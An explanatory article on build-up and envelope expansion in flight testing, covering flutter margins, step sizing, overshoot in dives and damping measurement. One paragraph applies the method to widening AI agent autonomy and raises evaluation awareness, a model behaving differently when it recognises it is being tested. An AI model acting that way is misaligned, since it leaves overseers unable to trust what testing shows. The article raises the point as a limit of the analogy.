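# The build-up approach in flight testing, and as a model for widening AI autonomy

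## What a flight envelope is and why it is opened in steps

In flight testing, crews fly a new or modified aircraft to measure how it behaves and to find the limits its later pilots will have to respect. The speeds, altitudes and maneuvers inside those limits make up the flight envelope. Test crews begin in a small region where the engineers trust their calculations, and widen it over many flights until it reaches the limits of the design. Engineers call this envelope expansion. It relies on a method called build-up, in which a crew reaches a demanding condition through a planned series of milder ones, and the team reviews the data from each condition before flying the next.

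### The edges of the envelope

Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer, described the edges of the envelope in Breaking Defense (2023). If an aircraft flies too fast, pressure can break its structure. If it flies too high, the air is too thin to fly in. If it flies too slowly, it stalls, meaning the airflow separates from the wing and the wing loses much of its lift. Engineers draw these limits as a graph, with speed along the bottom and altitude up the side. An airliner's graph has a nearly upright left edge, a flat top, and a right edge that rises straight at first and then bends back toward the left.

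The speed on that graph is not speed over the ground. Air thins with height, and the forces on an aircraft depend on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the moving air:

q = ½ρV²

where ρ is the density of the air and V is the aircraft's speed through it. Engineers therefore work in equivalent airspeed, the sea-level speed that would give the same dynamic pressure. At 40,000 feet the air has about a quarter of its sea-level density, so an airliner moving through it at 460 knots has an equivalent airspeed of only about 230.

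The left edge is the stall speed. A wing can produce only so much lift at a given dynamic pressure, so an aircraft of a given weight stalls at about the same equivalent airspeed at any altitude, and the edge is nearly vertical.

The right edge of the envelope is VMO/MMO, the highest speed and the highest Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) allowed in service. Under EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, part of the European Union's aviation rules, crews may not deliberately exceed it in climb, cruise or descent, except in authorized flight tests and pilot training. At low altitude, the speed limit protects the structure from excessive dynamic pressure. A Mach limit is also needed because, at high altitude, an aircraft gets close to the speed of sound while its equivalent airspeed is still modest, and shock waves form on it. According to the pilots' association AOPA,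 a shock wave moves aft as speed rises and can shift the center of lift aft too, which pitches the aircraft unexpectedly. If the wave reaches the control surfaces, their behavior becomes unpredictable. The Mach limit bends the right edge back because a fixed Mach number corresponds to a lower equivalent airspeed as the aircraft climbs. The stall speed does not fall with it, so the range of usable speeds narrows toward the top.

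Further right lies VD/MD, the design dive speed and Mach number, which the structure has to withstand but an airline crew should never reach. US rules set the minimum gap between design cruising speed and dive speed. Under the eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, cruising speed may be at most 80 percent of dive speed. Otherwise, the gap must be at least the larger of two amounts. One is the speed the aircraft would gain in a standard upset from steady cruise, in which it flies for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one and then pulls up at 1.5 g. The other is an allowance for gusts, instrument errors and production differences between airframes. At altitudes where Mach number sets the limit, this allowance is normally at least 0.07 Mach and never less than 0.05. At the 80 percent limit, dive speed is 25 percent above cruising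 speed, which means 56 percent more dynamic pressure, because dynamic pressure rises with the square of speed.

Maneuver adds a third axis, load factor, which is lift divided by weight, the "g" that people on board feel in a turn or a pull-up. Under the US rule in Syfert's *Flight maneuvering envelope*, an aircraft has to meet the strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the boundary. A companion rule, 14 CFR 25.337, which CustomsMobile reproduces, sets the positive limit at

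n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

with W the maximum takeoff weight in pounds, a floor of 2.5 and no need to go above 3.8. The formula gives exactly 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so any large airliner sits on the floor. That is the load in a level turn banked at about 66 degrees. The axes also interact. Stall speed rises with the square root of load factor, so at 2.5 g the left edge of the envelope moves about 58 percent to the right.

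### Flutter, and the strip beyond the dive speed

Flutter is a major reason crews take care near the right edge of the envelope. It is a self-feeding vibration in which the airflow puts energy into a bending or twisting structure faster than the structure loses it. Damping is how fast a vibration dies away, and flutter begins when damping reaches zero. To measure damping, the crew first makes the structure shake, either with a sharp tap on the controls or with a purpose-built device. Engineers call this excitation.

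The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also requires a margin. According to its *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), a manufacturer has to show freedom from flutter throughout the VD/MD envelope and for another 15 percent of equivalent airspeed outside it, or about 32 percent more dynamic pressure. Flight tests go only as far as the demonstrated dive speed. Manufacturers cover the rest by calculation, sometimes with help from wind-tunnel models, so even a finished envelope rests partly on prediction. Data from lower speeds are a large part of what makes the calculation believable.

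The aircraft must also be free from flutter across the range of fuel and payload, at engine settings from idle to full thrust, and with ice on its unprotected surfaces if it is to fly in icing conditions. A graph of speed against altitude therefore shows only a small part of the flight envelope.

### Why small steps

Build-up suits cases where engineers trust their predictions in the middle of the envelope and trust them less toward the edges. The predictions have to be good enough to make the first step safe, but if they were perfect, nobody would need to fly the steps. O'Connor notes that a first flight is often just a takeoff, a short trip around the landing pattern and a landing.

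J.J. Meijer of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR described the procedure for flutter testing in his chapter of Stoliker's *Introduction to Flight Test Engineering* (1995), a NATO handbook. The crew starts at test points where analysis predicts no flutter problem. A test point is a planned condition, such as a speed at an altitude, at which the crew flies a set maneuver and takes data. The engineers then compare the result with the prediction. If either the flutter engineer or the flight test engineer thinks the two differ significantly, testing halts until someone has explained the difference. A gate is the decision, made on stated evidence, whether to go on to the next step. The steps get smaller close to the predicted flutter speed, or whenever damping starts to drop quickly. The procedure has barely changed since. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) recommends opening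 the envelope gradually, with excitation and damping measurement between steps, and using steps of 5 to 10 km/h near the never-exceed speed for light aircraft.

A mismatch with the predictions stops the tests even when the aircraft is in no danger at that point. The same model produced the predictions for the harsher points still to come, and there is little reason to trust those if it was wrong in mild conditions.

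A rough condition captures how small a step has to be. The margin in hand must exceed what the step could use up:

m(V) > s × ΔV

Here m(V) is the margin at the current speed, ΔV is the size of the step, and s is the steepest loss of margin per knot that the engineers think possible. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the margin is damping. If damping is 0.06 and the worst plausible loss is 0.002 per knot, a 10-knot step reduces damping by at most 0.02, leaving at least 0.04. The team then measures damping at the new speed and uses that value to work out the next step. The weak point is s, which the team can't measure in advance and must estimate from the model and the trend so far.

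According to Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, the usual practice before 1935 was to fly the aircraft to its maximum speed and observe whether the structure stayed stable. That year, von Schlippe in Germany began to vibrate aircraft at progressively higher speeds and plot the response. Flying straight to maximum speed produces very little information for the risk. A crew that returns safely does not know whether flutter was 5 knots away or 100, and if the aircraft is lost, the engineers have few measurements from the flight.

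US certification practice now treats build-up as a formal safety measure. The FAA order *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), which applies to everyone who takes part in certification flight tests, defines mitigations as actions that reduce either the severity of a hazard's effect or the probability that the hazard occurs. Its example of reducing severity is a spin chute, a parachute that helps a crew recover from a spin, and its example of reducing probability is build-up. Build-up therefore makes flutter or loss of control less likely, but it does not help the crew once either has happened. Parachutes, spare altitude and a minimum crew on board are needed to limit the harm. The FAA also bases the level of approval a test needs on its risk before any mitigation, so a careful build-up does not lower that level.

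### What the method takes for granted

Build-up relies on the assumptions that the danger grows with the variable the crew is changing in steps, that the danger gives a measurable warning, and that the crew can retreat.

Starting with the "milder" points is only safer if danger grows with the variable being increased. This holds for steady air loads, because pressure always rises with equivalent airspeed. It is less reliable for flutter. Kehoe mentions flutter at 55 mph on home-built aircraft and describes the transonic range, around the speed of sound, as the most critical, so the most dangerous speed is not necessarily the highest. Other dangers, such as fatigue, do not follow the speed axis at all. Fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. It grows with use, so a crew can clear every speed and altitude on the graph and still know almost nothing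 about it, as the de Havilland Comet airliner showed in the 1950s.

Some hazards give much more warning than others. AOPA points out that Mach effects come on gradually and that exceeding the limit by a few hundredths of Mach does not reduce control margins, which is why jets have a "maximum operating" limit where light aircraft have a "never exceed" speed. Build-up handles a hazard like that well. Flutter gives much less warning, by Kehoe's account. A crew still has to fly close to the actual flutter speed before it can detect the approaching instability, engineers cannot accurately extrapolate damping trends to higher speeds, and a stable aircraft can become unstable with a change of only a few knots. In the condition above, s can therefore be far larger than anything in the data so far. If damping falls by 0.02 per knot, the 10-knot step that looked generous takes the aircraft well past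 zero damping.

Test teams plan for retreat by agreeing before the flight on a knock-it-off call, a radio call that stops a test at once, and on the criteria for making it. But some hazards develop too fast for a call to help. For flutter tests, Bingelis (1989), in *Stage Three*, told amateur builders testing their own aircraft to strike the stick only after the nose has started to rise and the speed has started to fall, so that the aircraft is already slowing down if flutter begins. He still told them to wear a parachute, because flutter can break up the structure before a pilot can react. In a spin, the more turns the pilot allows before starting the recovery, the greater the risk that the spin goes flat and recovery becomes difficult or impossible.

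An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps toward a goal. Its autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving or watching each action. O'Connor proposed envelope expansion for AI because testing every possible use and abuse of a system is, as he put it in Breaking Defense, "a virtually infinite task", so testers have to start from the uses they trust and expand carefully. It seems developers could increase autonomy the same way, granting a little more at a time and reviewing what the agent did before each increase. But a model might recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result, whereas the speed at which an airframe flutters doesn't depend on whether it is being measured.

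## Planning and flying the steps in speed, altitude and maneuver

Before the first test point, the planners of an envelope expansion must decide where it is safe to begin, which variable to raise first, how far to raise it at each step, and how many versions of the aircraft to repeat the sequence with. They base all of these decisions on predictions made on the ground.

### Predictions before the first flight

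Engineers predict flutter using a mathematical model of the aircraft's stiffness, its mass and the air forces on it. They first work out the vibration modes, the patterns in which the structure naturally bends or twists, each at its own frequency. They then calculate how the frequency and damping of each mode change with speed. The predicted flutter speed is the lowest speed at which the damping of some mode reaches zero.

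Engineers can check this model on the ground. In a ground vibration test, they support the complete aircraft, shake it, and record the motion at many points. The FAA's guidance recommends a suspension that keeps the aircraft's movement on its supports separate from the bending of the airframe. The test measures the frequencies, shapes and damping of the modes in still air, and engineers correct the model if its calculated values differ. The test doesn't measure air forces, but engineers can study those by putting a scaled physical model in a wind tunnel. To show directly that a design is free from flutter, they must scale the stiffness, mass, geometry and dynamic pressure correctly, and also match the Mach number if shock waves matter. A rougher model is enough to find a trend, such as the effect of payload. Engineers can also use wind tunnels to test conditions that would be impractical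 in flight, such as a broken structural part.

Engineers next vary the model's inputs to see how far the predicted flutter speed shifts if those inputs are slightly wrong. Paint, repairs, water and ice add mass to control surfaces, while worn hinges and air trapped in hydraulic actuators reduce stiffness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts flutter at 520 knots and that plausible errors could lower this to 470. The plan then has to treat 470 knots as the speed to be wary of.

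According to the FAA, the behavior of surfaces that meet each other, as in a T-tail, is harder to calculate than that of a plain wing. It also lists shock effects, buffeting and control-surface buzz (a rapid, small oscillation) for evaluation in flight, because analysis cannot yet handle them. Flight tests provide the first real evidence about these effects, so a planner has little reason to take large steps.

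In Meijer's chapter of Stoliker, flutter engineers use calculations and wind tunnel results to mark out where the crew may fly without flutter testing. They have to clear a starting region by calculation alone, with a good margin, because the aircraft must take off and climb before anyone can test it. They choose the first test speed and altitude from a conservative reading of the predicted flutter modes.

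### Which variable to raise first

According to Kehoe, crews usually fly a series of stabilized test points in order of rising dynamic pressure and Mach number. At each point, the aircraft holds a constant speed and altitude while the crew excites the structure. Both variables determine the order because both affect flutter. Dynamic pressure sets the size of the air forces, and Mach number changes their distribution, especially once shock waves form.

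The FAA's guidance supports this order for wings and tails, which are more likely to flutter at high dynamic pressure and at high subsonic and transonic Mach numbers. It gives less support for control surfaces, because their flutter can occur in any speed regime and has historically been the most common form. A crew that works upward in speed therefore can't assume that an aileron won't flutter at the early points.

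If the crew simply accelerates at one altitude, dynamic pressure and Mach number rise together, and nobody can tell from that run alone which of them caused a drop in damping. Changing altitude separates them. Mach number and equivalent airspeed are linked by

M = V / (661.5 × √δ)

where V is equivalent airspeed in knots, 661.5 knots is the speed of sound at sea level in the standard atmosphere, and δ is the air pressure as a fraction of its sea-level value. An equivalent airspeed of 300 knots is Mach 0.45 at sea level, Mach 0.67 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.83 at 30,000 feet. A crew that climbs while holding 300 knots meets the same dynamic pressure all the way up, while Mach number nearly doubles.

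Conversely, a crew holding Mach 0.8 while descending from 40,000 to 30,000 feet goes from 228 to 288 knots of equivalent airspeed, and dynamic pressure rises by 60 percent. Altitude is therefore a separate step variable, and a descent at constant Mach can be a harsher step than it looks on the instruments.

Meijer describes crews raising speed or Mach number in increments, either at constant altitude or along a line of constant dynamic pressure. A constant-altitude build-up usually begins high, where dynamic pressure is lowest for a given Mach number, so the crew first encounters shock waves while the aerodynamic forces are still modest and there is more room to recover. The crew can then repeat the run lower down, where the same Mach numbers bring larger forces.

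Light aircraft are tested in a different order, because Mach number hardly matters to them. The FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2015) puts stalls in flight hours 11 to 20, and stability and control in hours 21 to 35. Flutter, spins and accelerated stalls (stalls in a turn or pull-up) follow, and tests at maximum weight and at the highest usable altitude come after hour 35. It makes sense to test the low-speed limit early because every flight ends near it, in a landing.

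### How large a step

Dynamic pressure grows with the square of equivalent airspeed, so equal steps on the airspeed indicator add more pressure as speed rises. Going from 300 to 320 knots adds 12,400 to the square of the speed (102,400 minus 90,000), while going from 400 to 420 knots adds 16,400 (176,400 minus 160,000). The second step looks the same in the cockpit but adds about a third more dynamic pressure than the first.

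The table compares two ways of getting from 300 to 420 knots, one in equal steps of speed and the other in equal steps of dynamic pressure.

| Step | Equal steps of 20 knots | Added speed squared | Equal steps of about 12,300 in speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 to 320 | 12,400 | 300 to 320 |
| 2 | 320 to 340 | 13,200 | 320 to 339 |
| 3 | 340 to 360 | 14,000 | 339 to 356 |
| 4 | 360 to 380 | 14,800 | 356 to 373 |
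| 5 | 380 to 400 | 15,600 | 373 to 390 |
| 6 | 400 to 420 | 16,400 | 390 to 405 |
| 7 | | | 405 to 420 |

Equal steps of pressure require one extra test point, and the last step is only 15 knots. This is a reasonable starting plan for steady air loads but isn't enough for flutter, because damping can change slowly over most of the range and then quickly near the end. Meijer's rule of smaller steps near the predicted flutter speed also accounts for the engineers' confidence in the analysis. A planner might therefore halve the last two or three steps of the equal-pressure plan.

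A speed step can also be too small to give much useful information. Engineers look for a trend in damping as speed rises, but every damping measurement has some scatter. If the scatter is 0.01 and damping falls by 0.0005 per knot, two points 5 knots apart differ by only 0.0025, which is too little to distinguish from the scatter. The short step still limits the danger, but the trend shows up only over several steps. The FAA's guidance similarly advises manufacturers to try to identify a clear trend of damping against speed and, if they can't, to fly enough points to be confident that there is no adverse trend.

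### The 15 percent beyond the last step

The flown steps end at the demonstrated dive speed and Mach number, VDF/MDF, and calculation covers the 15 percent beyond. Section 25.629 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, requires manufacturers to apply that margin in equivalent airspeed at every point of the VD/MD envelope, both at constant altitude and at constant Mach number. Because dynamic pressure rises with the square of speed, the margin in dynamic pressure is 32 percent. For an aircraft with a dive speed of 400 knots, the enlarged limit is 460 knots. That raises the square of the speed by 51,600, more than three times the increase from 400 to 420 knots in the table.

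Nobody flies this margin, and part of it is physically impossible to reach. At constant altitude, 15 percent more airspeed is also 15 percent more Mach number, so an MD of 0.90 would become 1.035. Manufacturers may stop at Mach 1.0 if MD is below 1.0 at all design altitudes. At constant Mach number, raising equivalent airspeed by 15 percent requires descending to denser air, where the pressure is 32 percent higher. An aircraft already at sea level cannot do this, and the FAA notes that some of the required combinations of Mach number and equivalent airspeed correspond to altitudes below sea level.

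The reachable part would be dangerous even without flutter, because a crew that flew well past VD and MD could break the aircraft. Airbus' *Flutter Tests* (2023) explains that these are the highest speeds engineers use to calculate the structure's loads. Airbus describes its own tests as flights up to VD/MD "with a calculated margin of 15%".

The flown points still provide evidence about the calculated ones. Section 25.629 requires a proper margin of damping at all speeds up to VDF/MDF, with no large and rapid reduction in damping as the aircraft approaches those speeds. If damping at the 400-knot dive speed is 0.05 and falling by 0.001 per knot, a straight-line extrapolation reaches zero at 450 knots, below the required 460. The aircraft would have been stable at every point the crew flew but would still have too little margin.

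The size of the margin is a convention that has changed over time. In the mid-1940s, according to the FAA, US rules applied a factor of 1.2 to equivalent airspeed, which raises dynamic pressure by 44 percent. Today's requirement is lighter for an aircraft with a failure on board. Manufacturers must show stability up to VD/MD without the enlargement, or up to an envelope based on 15 percent more than the design cruising speed, whichever is greater. If an aircraft's cruising speed is 80 percent of its dive speed, 15 percent above cruise is only 92 percent of dive speed, so the dive speed applies. The cruise-based figure matters for aircraft whose automatic speed limiting allows a narrower gap between cruising and dive speed.

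Speed protection systems can also interfere with the test. An FAA working group found that an aircraft whose pilots cannot override its speed protection might be unable to reach its intended VDF/MDF while its flight controls are working normally. Manufacturers and authorities had handled this differently because they had no precise definition of the demonstrated speeds.

### Load factor and angle of attack

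In maneuvers, planners have two more variables to raise: load factor and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift rises with it until the wing stalls. The two are tied together by

n = q × S × C / W

where n is load factor, q is dynamic pressure, S is wing area, W is weight, and C is the lift coefficient, a number that rises with angle of attack up to the stall.

An aircraft might stall at 120 knots in level flight and have a structural limit of 2.5 g. At 120 knots, the wing can produce at most 1 g of lift, so the pilot can explore high angles of attack without overloading the structure. At 240 knots, dynamic pressure is four times as high and 2.5 g takes only about 60 percent of the available lift, so the pilot can explore high load factors far from the stall. Crews can therefore build up the two variables separately, with angle of attack at low speed and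 load factor at high speed.

The two limits meet at 190 knots (120 times the square root of 2.5), where the wing is about to stall just as the structure reaches its limit load. It makes sense to fly the combined points last, when the crew already knows how the aircraft behaves near each limit separately. The amateur builders' handbook likewise puts plain stalls well before accelerated ones.

Load testing also has an intermediate stop. *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, by Hashii and Thompson, draws on the experience of a US Air Force test wing and a NASA research center. In its example, the team makes a planned pause after the tests at 80 percent of design limit load, the highest load engineers expect the structure to meet in service, and considers what it has learned before the tests at 100 percent. If load is roughly proportional to load factor, an airliner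 with a 2.5 g limit would pause at 2.0 g.

Bank angle, like airspeed, is a misleading measure of these steps. In a level turn, load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. Going from 1.5 to 2.0 g takes about 12 degrees more bank, from 48 to 60, but going from 2.0 to 2.5 g takes only about 6 more. A pilot who adds the same amount of bank each time will overshoot 2.5 g.

Crews often raise the load factor at high speed with a windup turn, in which the pilot progressively tightens the turn and usually descends to keep the speed from falling. Meijer mentions it as a way to find out how g affects flutter. It might do so because a wing's skin can buckle near its limit load, which lowers the stiffness, and because a bent wing carries its air loads differently. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers whose aircraft are sensitive to these effects should show freedom from flutter at every load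 the maneuvering envelope allows.

Load factor (g) can be harder than speed to order from mild to severe. Some fighters carrying particular combinations of external stores (bombs, missiles or fuel tanks hung under the wings) develop a limit cycle oscillation, a vibration that grows to a certain size and stays there. Kehoe mentions such combinations on the F-16, F-18 and F-111. Flight tests showed that the amplitude could increase or decrease with load factor and airspeed. A planner therefore can't assume that the low-g points are the mild ones, and has to check the effect of both raising and lowering g.

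### Which versions of the aircraft to fly

An aircraft's mass and balance change during every flight. Burning fuel from the wings removes mass where they bend, which shifts the frequencies of the vibration modes. Flutter often involves two modes whose frequencies have moved close together, so the worst case may be a partly full tank. The center of gravity matters most for handling, because the aircraft is less stable in pitch when it is far aft and needs more elevator to raise the nose when it is far forward.

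US rules require manufacturers to investigate each probable combination of weight and center of gravity, unless they can reasonably infer the result from combinations already investigated (14 CFR 25.21, reproduced by CustomsMobile). This exception keeps a program to a manageable size. For flutter, the FAA's guidance has manufacturers choose which configurations to fly based on analysis and any model tests.

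The problem is much larger for military aircraft. Meijer points out that planners must also consider intermediate configurations, such as those after the aircraft releases some stores, with partly filled tanks, or after a fuel transfer failure. For example, a fighter with seven attachment points and three possible loads at each has 3^7, or 2,187, combinations, not counting fuel states. No program can fly a speed build-up for each, so engineers use a model to predict the flutter speed of every configuration and fly a selection of those with the lowest predictions. This approach depends heavily on the model ranking the configurations correctly.

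Clearing even a single configuration takes a lot of testing. Kehoe reports that the F-14 fighter needed 489 shaker sweeps to clear the envelope of the basic airplane. In a sweep, an exciter runs through a range of frequencies while instruments record the response. The F-15 needed 132 sweeps and 156 frequency dwells, in which the exciter holds one frequency. Among business jets, the Gulfstream III needed 177 sweeps and the Gulfstream II ER 264. The shaking is a small part of the work. Kehoe lists 15 seconds for a sweep with one of the F-14's exciters, and at that rate 489 sweeps take about two hours. Most of the work is in the many flights needed to bring the aircraft to each condition and hold it there.

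Computers cut the time needed at each test point, but Kehoe found that the total time to clear an envelope had risen, because engineers analyzed more data at each point and more sophisticated designs needed more points.

FlightGlobal's *Light business jet safely concludes high-speed flights without flutter* reports that one prototype of a small jet, the Sino Swearingen SJ30-2, flew 60 hours of high-speed tests to confirm a maximum operating speed of Mach 0.83. It flew with and without its yaw damper (a device that suppresses side-to-side swinging) and dived to Mach 0.90, a margin of 0.07 above the operating limit. The company ran these tests after an earlier prototype crashed in 2003 during high-speed flutter testing, killing the test pilot.

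### When the aircraft flies past the planned step

The plan assumes that the aircraft will not overshoot its test points. Kehoe considers the acceleration from one test point to the next the most critical part of a flutter expansion. During the acceleration, nobody is quantitatively analyzing the response, and the engineers rely on intuition, experience and the traces on their strip charts. An aircraft that accelerates too far is flying at a speed that no one has cleared. Meijer therefore calls for tighter airspeed tolerances near the edge of the envelope, usually with no positive tolerance, so the crew may fly below the target speed but not above it. Holding such tolerances generally takes special speed instruments, such as a sensor on a nose boom or a cone trailed behind the aircraft.

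The last steps are also the hardest to fly accurately. An airliner or business jet usually can't reach its dive speed in level flight, so the pilot has to dive to it, take data within a band of altitudes, and pull out. The pilot has little time to do this. By a rough calculation, an aircraft in a 7.5-degree dive with thrust equal to drag gains about 2.5 knots every second, or about Mach 0.004 at high altitude. A 1.5 g pull-out from that angle at Mach 0.9 takes about 7 seconds, and the aircraft could gain another Mach 0.015 during it. To peak at Mach 0.90, the pilot would have to start pulling out at about 0.885. Rising drag and a closed throttle reduce the gain, but the pilot has to know by how much.

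Temperature inversions and wind shear can carry the aircraft past its target Mach number even when the pilot flies the dive as planned. Mach number is true airspeed divided by the speed of sound, which falls as air gets colder. Air normally warms as an aircraft descends, which holds Mach number down in a dive. In an inversion the lower air is colder, so Mach number rises even if the aircraft doesn't accelerate. At Mach 0.85 and a typical high-altitude temperature, each degree Celsius of cooling adds about 0.002, so a 10-degree inversion adds about 0.02. Wind shear is a change of wind over a short distance. If the headwind increases by 10 knots as the aircraft descends, its airspeed jumps by nearly as much before it can slow down, which adds about another 0.017. Together these changes add about Mach 0.037. If a plan raises Mach number by 0.02 at a time, this overshoot carries the aircraft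 past the next test point and most of the way to the one after, before anyone has reviewed any data. It also raises dynamic pressure about 9 percent above the planned value.

A series of milder dives gives the crew a better chance of noticing all this in time. It also shows the pilot how quickly this aircraft gains speed and how much more it gains in the pull-out. A team can't infer the temperature of the air below this aircraft from its success with other aircraft on other days, so a good record is not a reason to skip the milder dives, though a team may be tempted to because they take time and look like waste when nothing goes wrong. Test crews treat the build-up in dives as a subject in its own right. The program of the Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *2012 Flight Test Safety Workshop* (2012) lists a talk on refining it by Maurice Girard and Aaron Tobias of Cessna.

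Better guidance and more practice also help a pilot hit the planned condition. Kehoe reports that in the 1980s it became possible for a ground computer to calculate the difference between the desired and actual Mach number and altitude and send it to a cockpit display. Pilots who flew by this display held their test conditions exceptionally accurately. Hashii and Thompson recommend rehearsing difficult maneuvers in a simulator shortly before the flight, with the pilot and engineers who will carry out the real mission. The engineers can then see how the pilot flies the maneuver, which may differ from the ideal version in their predictions. Simulators have traditionally lacked realistic structural responses, so they help people practice the maneuver but not recognize flutter. Practice also reduces how often a pilot misses the condition and has to repeat the maneuver. Hashii and Thompson warn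 that many repeats bring fatigue and frustration, which raise the risk of overloading the aircraft.

A planner can allow for overshoot in the arithmetic too. The earlier condition for a safe step compared the margin in hand with the loss over the planned step. The planned step is too small a number to use there, because the aircraft may go further:

m(V) > s × (ΔV + o)

where o is the largest overshoot the team thinks possible. In the earlier example, damping was 0.06, the worst plausible loss was 0.002 per knot, and a 10-knot step left at least 0.04. At 30,000 feet, the Mach 0.037 from the inversion and the wind shear is about 13 knots of equivalent airspeed. The 10-knot step becomes a 23-knot step, and damping could fall to about 0.014. With an overshoot of only 2 knots, it would stay above 0.035.

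## Measuring how close an aircraft is to flutter

The step-size calculations so far assume the current damping is known. Test crews measure it by shaking the aircraft in flight and recording how fast the vibration dies away. If they shake it too weakly, or in the wrong place, the aircraft can look stable when it is close to flutter.

### How bending and twisting combine

A wing can bend, so that its tip moves up and down, and it can twist, so that its front edge rises and falls relative to its back edge. In still air, each motion has its own frequency. As speed rises, the two frequencies usually move toward each other, mainly because the air weakens the wing's resistance to twisting, which lowers the twisting frequency. When the front edge tilts up, the extra lift acts ahead of the line the wing twists around, so it tilts the wing up further.

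*The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations* (von Schlippe, 1936) describes a model wing 60 cm long and 12 cm from front to back, tested in a wind tunnel. The wing bent at 8.5 cycles per second (hertz) and twisted at 13.3. When it fluttered, at an air speed of 24 meters per second, it bent and twisted together at 10.7 hertz.

A shared frequency matters because it fixes the timing between the two motions, and the timing decides whether the air adds energy or removes it. Over one cycle, the lift caused by the twist does this much work on the bending motion:

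work = π × L × h × sin φ

where L is the size of the changing lift, h is the size of the bending motion and φ is how far the twist runs ahead of the bending. If the two peak together, φ is zero. The lift then helps the wing along for half of the cycle, hinders it for the other half, and does no net work. If the twist is a quarter of a cycle ahead, the lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving all the way round, like someone pushing a child on a swing. While the frequencies differ, φ keeps drifting and the pushes cancel out over time.

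L grows with dynamic pressure, so the energy the wing gains per cycle grows with speed. Flutter begins when this gain equals the energy the wing loses to friction in its structure and to air resistance.

At low speed, the air's main effect is to damp the wing's motion. Von Schlippe calculated how strongly a wing would respond to steady shaking as speed rose. The response first shrank because of this damping, then reached a minimum and climbed steeply near the flutter speed. A crew may therefore see damping improve over its first few test points, but this is weak evidence about damping at later ones.

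### From a shaken structure to a damping value

The crew first has to excite the structure. Kehoe compares the common methods:

| Method | How it works | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pulse | The pilot jerks the stick or pedals | Needs no extra equipment, and the decay is easy to read | Reaches only about 10 hertz, and pulses vary |
| Thruster, or "bonker" | A small rocket fires for 18 to 26 milliseconds | Short enough to use in a dive | Fires once, and covering 5 to 50 hertz usually takes three burn times |
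| Inertia shaker | A motor swings a weight | Strong at high frequencies | Weak at low frequencies, and often heavy |
| Aerodynamic vane | A small airfoil oscillates at a wing or tail tip | Strong at low frequencies, and repeatable | Maximum force varies with the square of equivalent airspeed, so it is small at low speed |
| Turbulence | The crew flies in rough air | Needs no exciter, and shakes every surface at once | Mostly reaches low frequencies, and needs long recordings |

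Between the 1950s and the 1970s, many crews used a sweep to find the frequencies at which the structure responded most. They then held the exciter at each of those frequencies and stopped it abruptly, so that the vibration died away freely.

Sensors on the structure, usually accelerometers, record the response. Their placement matters because every vibration mode has lines along which the structure hardly moves. Goldman's *Flutter Substantiation Tests on a Transavia PL-12/T-300 Airtruk* describes a ground test in which the first survey missed the wing's twisting modes because the shaker and the accelerometer were close to such a line.

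Engineers then work out frequency and damping from the recording. Frequency is the number of cycles per second. To find the damping, they compare the heights of two peaks some cycles apart. Suppose that the vibration has an amplitude of 1.00 at one peak and 0.53 five cycles later. The logarithmic decrement δ, the natural logarithm of the shrinkage per cycle, is

δ = (1/5) × ln(1.00 / 0.53) = 0.127

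So the vibration loses about 12 percent of its amplitude in each cycle. Dividing δ by 2π gives the damping ratio, ζ, which is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent the structure from oscillating at all:

ζ ≈ 0.127 / 6.28 = 0.020

Flutter engineers more often use the structural damping coefficient, g, which is twice the damping ratio when damping is small:

g ≈ 2 × 0.020 = 0.040

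If one team reports ζ and another reads it as g, the second team's damping figure will be off by a factor of two. The invented damping values in the earlier examples, such as 0.06, are best read as values of g.

Misreading the fifth peak by 5 percent of the starting amplitude in either direction changes g noticeably. If the peak is really 0.58, g is 0.035, and if it is 0.48, g is 0.047, a difference of about 0.012.

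The method also needs a vibration at a single frequency, but real recordings contain several. Engineers filter out the others, or add and subtract signals from opposite sides of the aircraft to separate motions that are the same on both sides from those that are opposite. Neither works well when two modes of the same type have nearly the same frequency. Bending-twisting flutter brings the frequencies of two modes together, so the damping gets harder to measure as the aircraft nears flutter. Since the 1970s, engineers have used computers to estimate the damping by fitting a mathematical model to the whole response.

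Engineers can also read damping from a sweep, because a lightly damped mode gives a tall, narrow peak. The width of the peak, measured at 71 percent of its height, is about g times the frequency, so a 10-hertz mode with a g of 0.04 has a peak about 0.4 hertz wide. The F-14's 15-second sweep ran from 5 to 50 hertz, and Kehoe lists a 90-second sweep from 1 to 20 hertz for the DC-10. If both sweeps raise the frequency by a constant percentage per second, the F-14's crosses that peak in about a quarter of a second, fewer than three cycles, and the DC-10's takes more than a second. The vibration can't build up fully in three cycles. Unless the analysis allows for this, the peak comes out too low and too wide, and the damping looks higher than it is.

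Finally, the engineers plot the frequency and damping of each mode against speed, next to the curves they calculated before the flight. Frequency is easier to measure accurately than damping. If the frequencies of two modes start to converge at a lower speed than calculated, that is a reason to stop even if the damping still looks adequate.

### How much damping is enough

The usual minimum damping is g = 0.03, which the US military flutter specification, MIL-A-8870, requires for any critical mode up to the aircraft's limit speed. With that much damping, a vibration falls to 0.62 of its original amplitude in five cycles, compared with 0.53 in the worked example, so a marginal result and a comfortable one look fairly similar on a chart.

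The US civil rule for airliners, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, gives no number for the "proper margin of damping" it requires. The FAA's August 2024 advisory circular, AC 25.629-1C, explains how manufacturers can comply, but it is only guidance, and they may propose other methods. The 2015 small-aircraft standard from ASTM, a standards organization, also gives no figure for its "proper margin". In civil testing, therefore, the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on how much damping is enough.

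### Von Schlippe's method and its instruments

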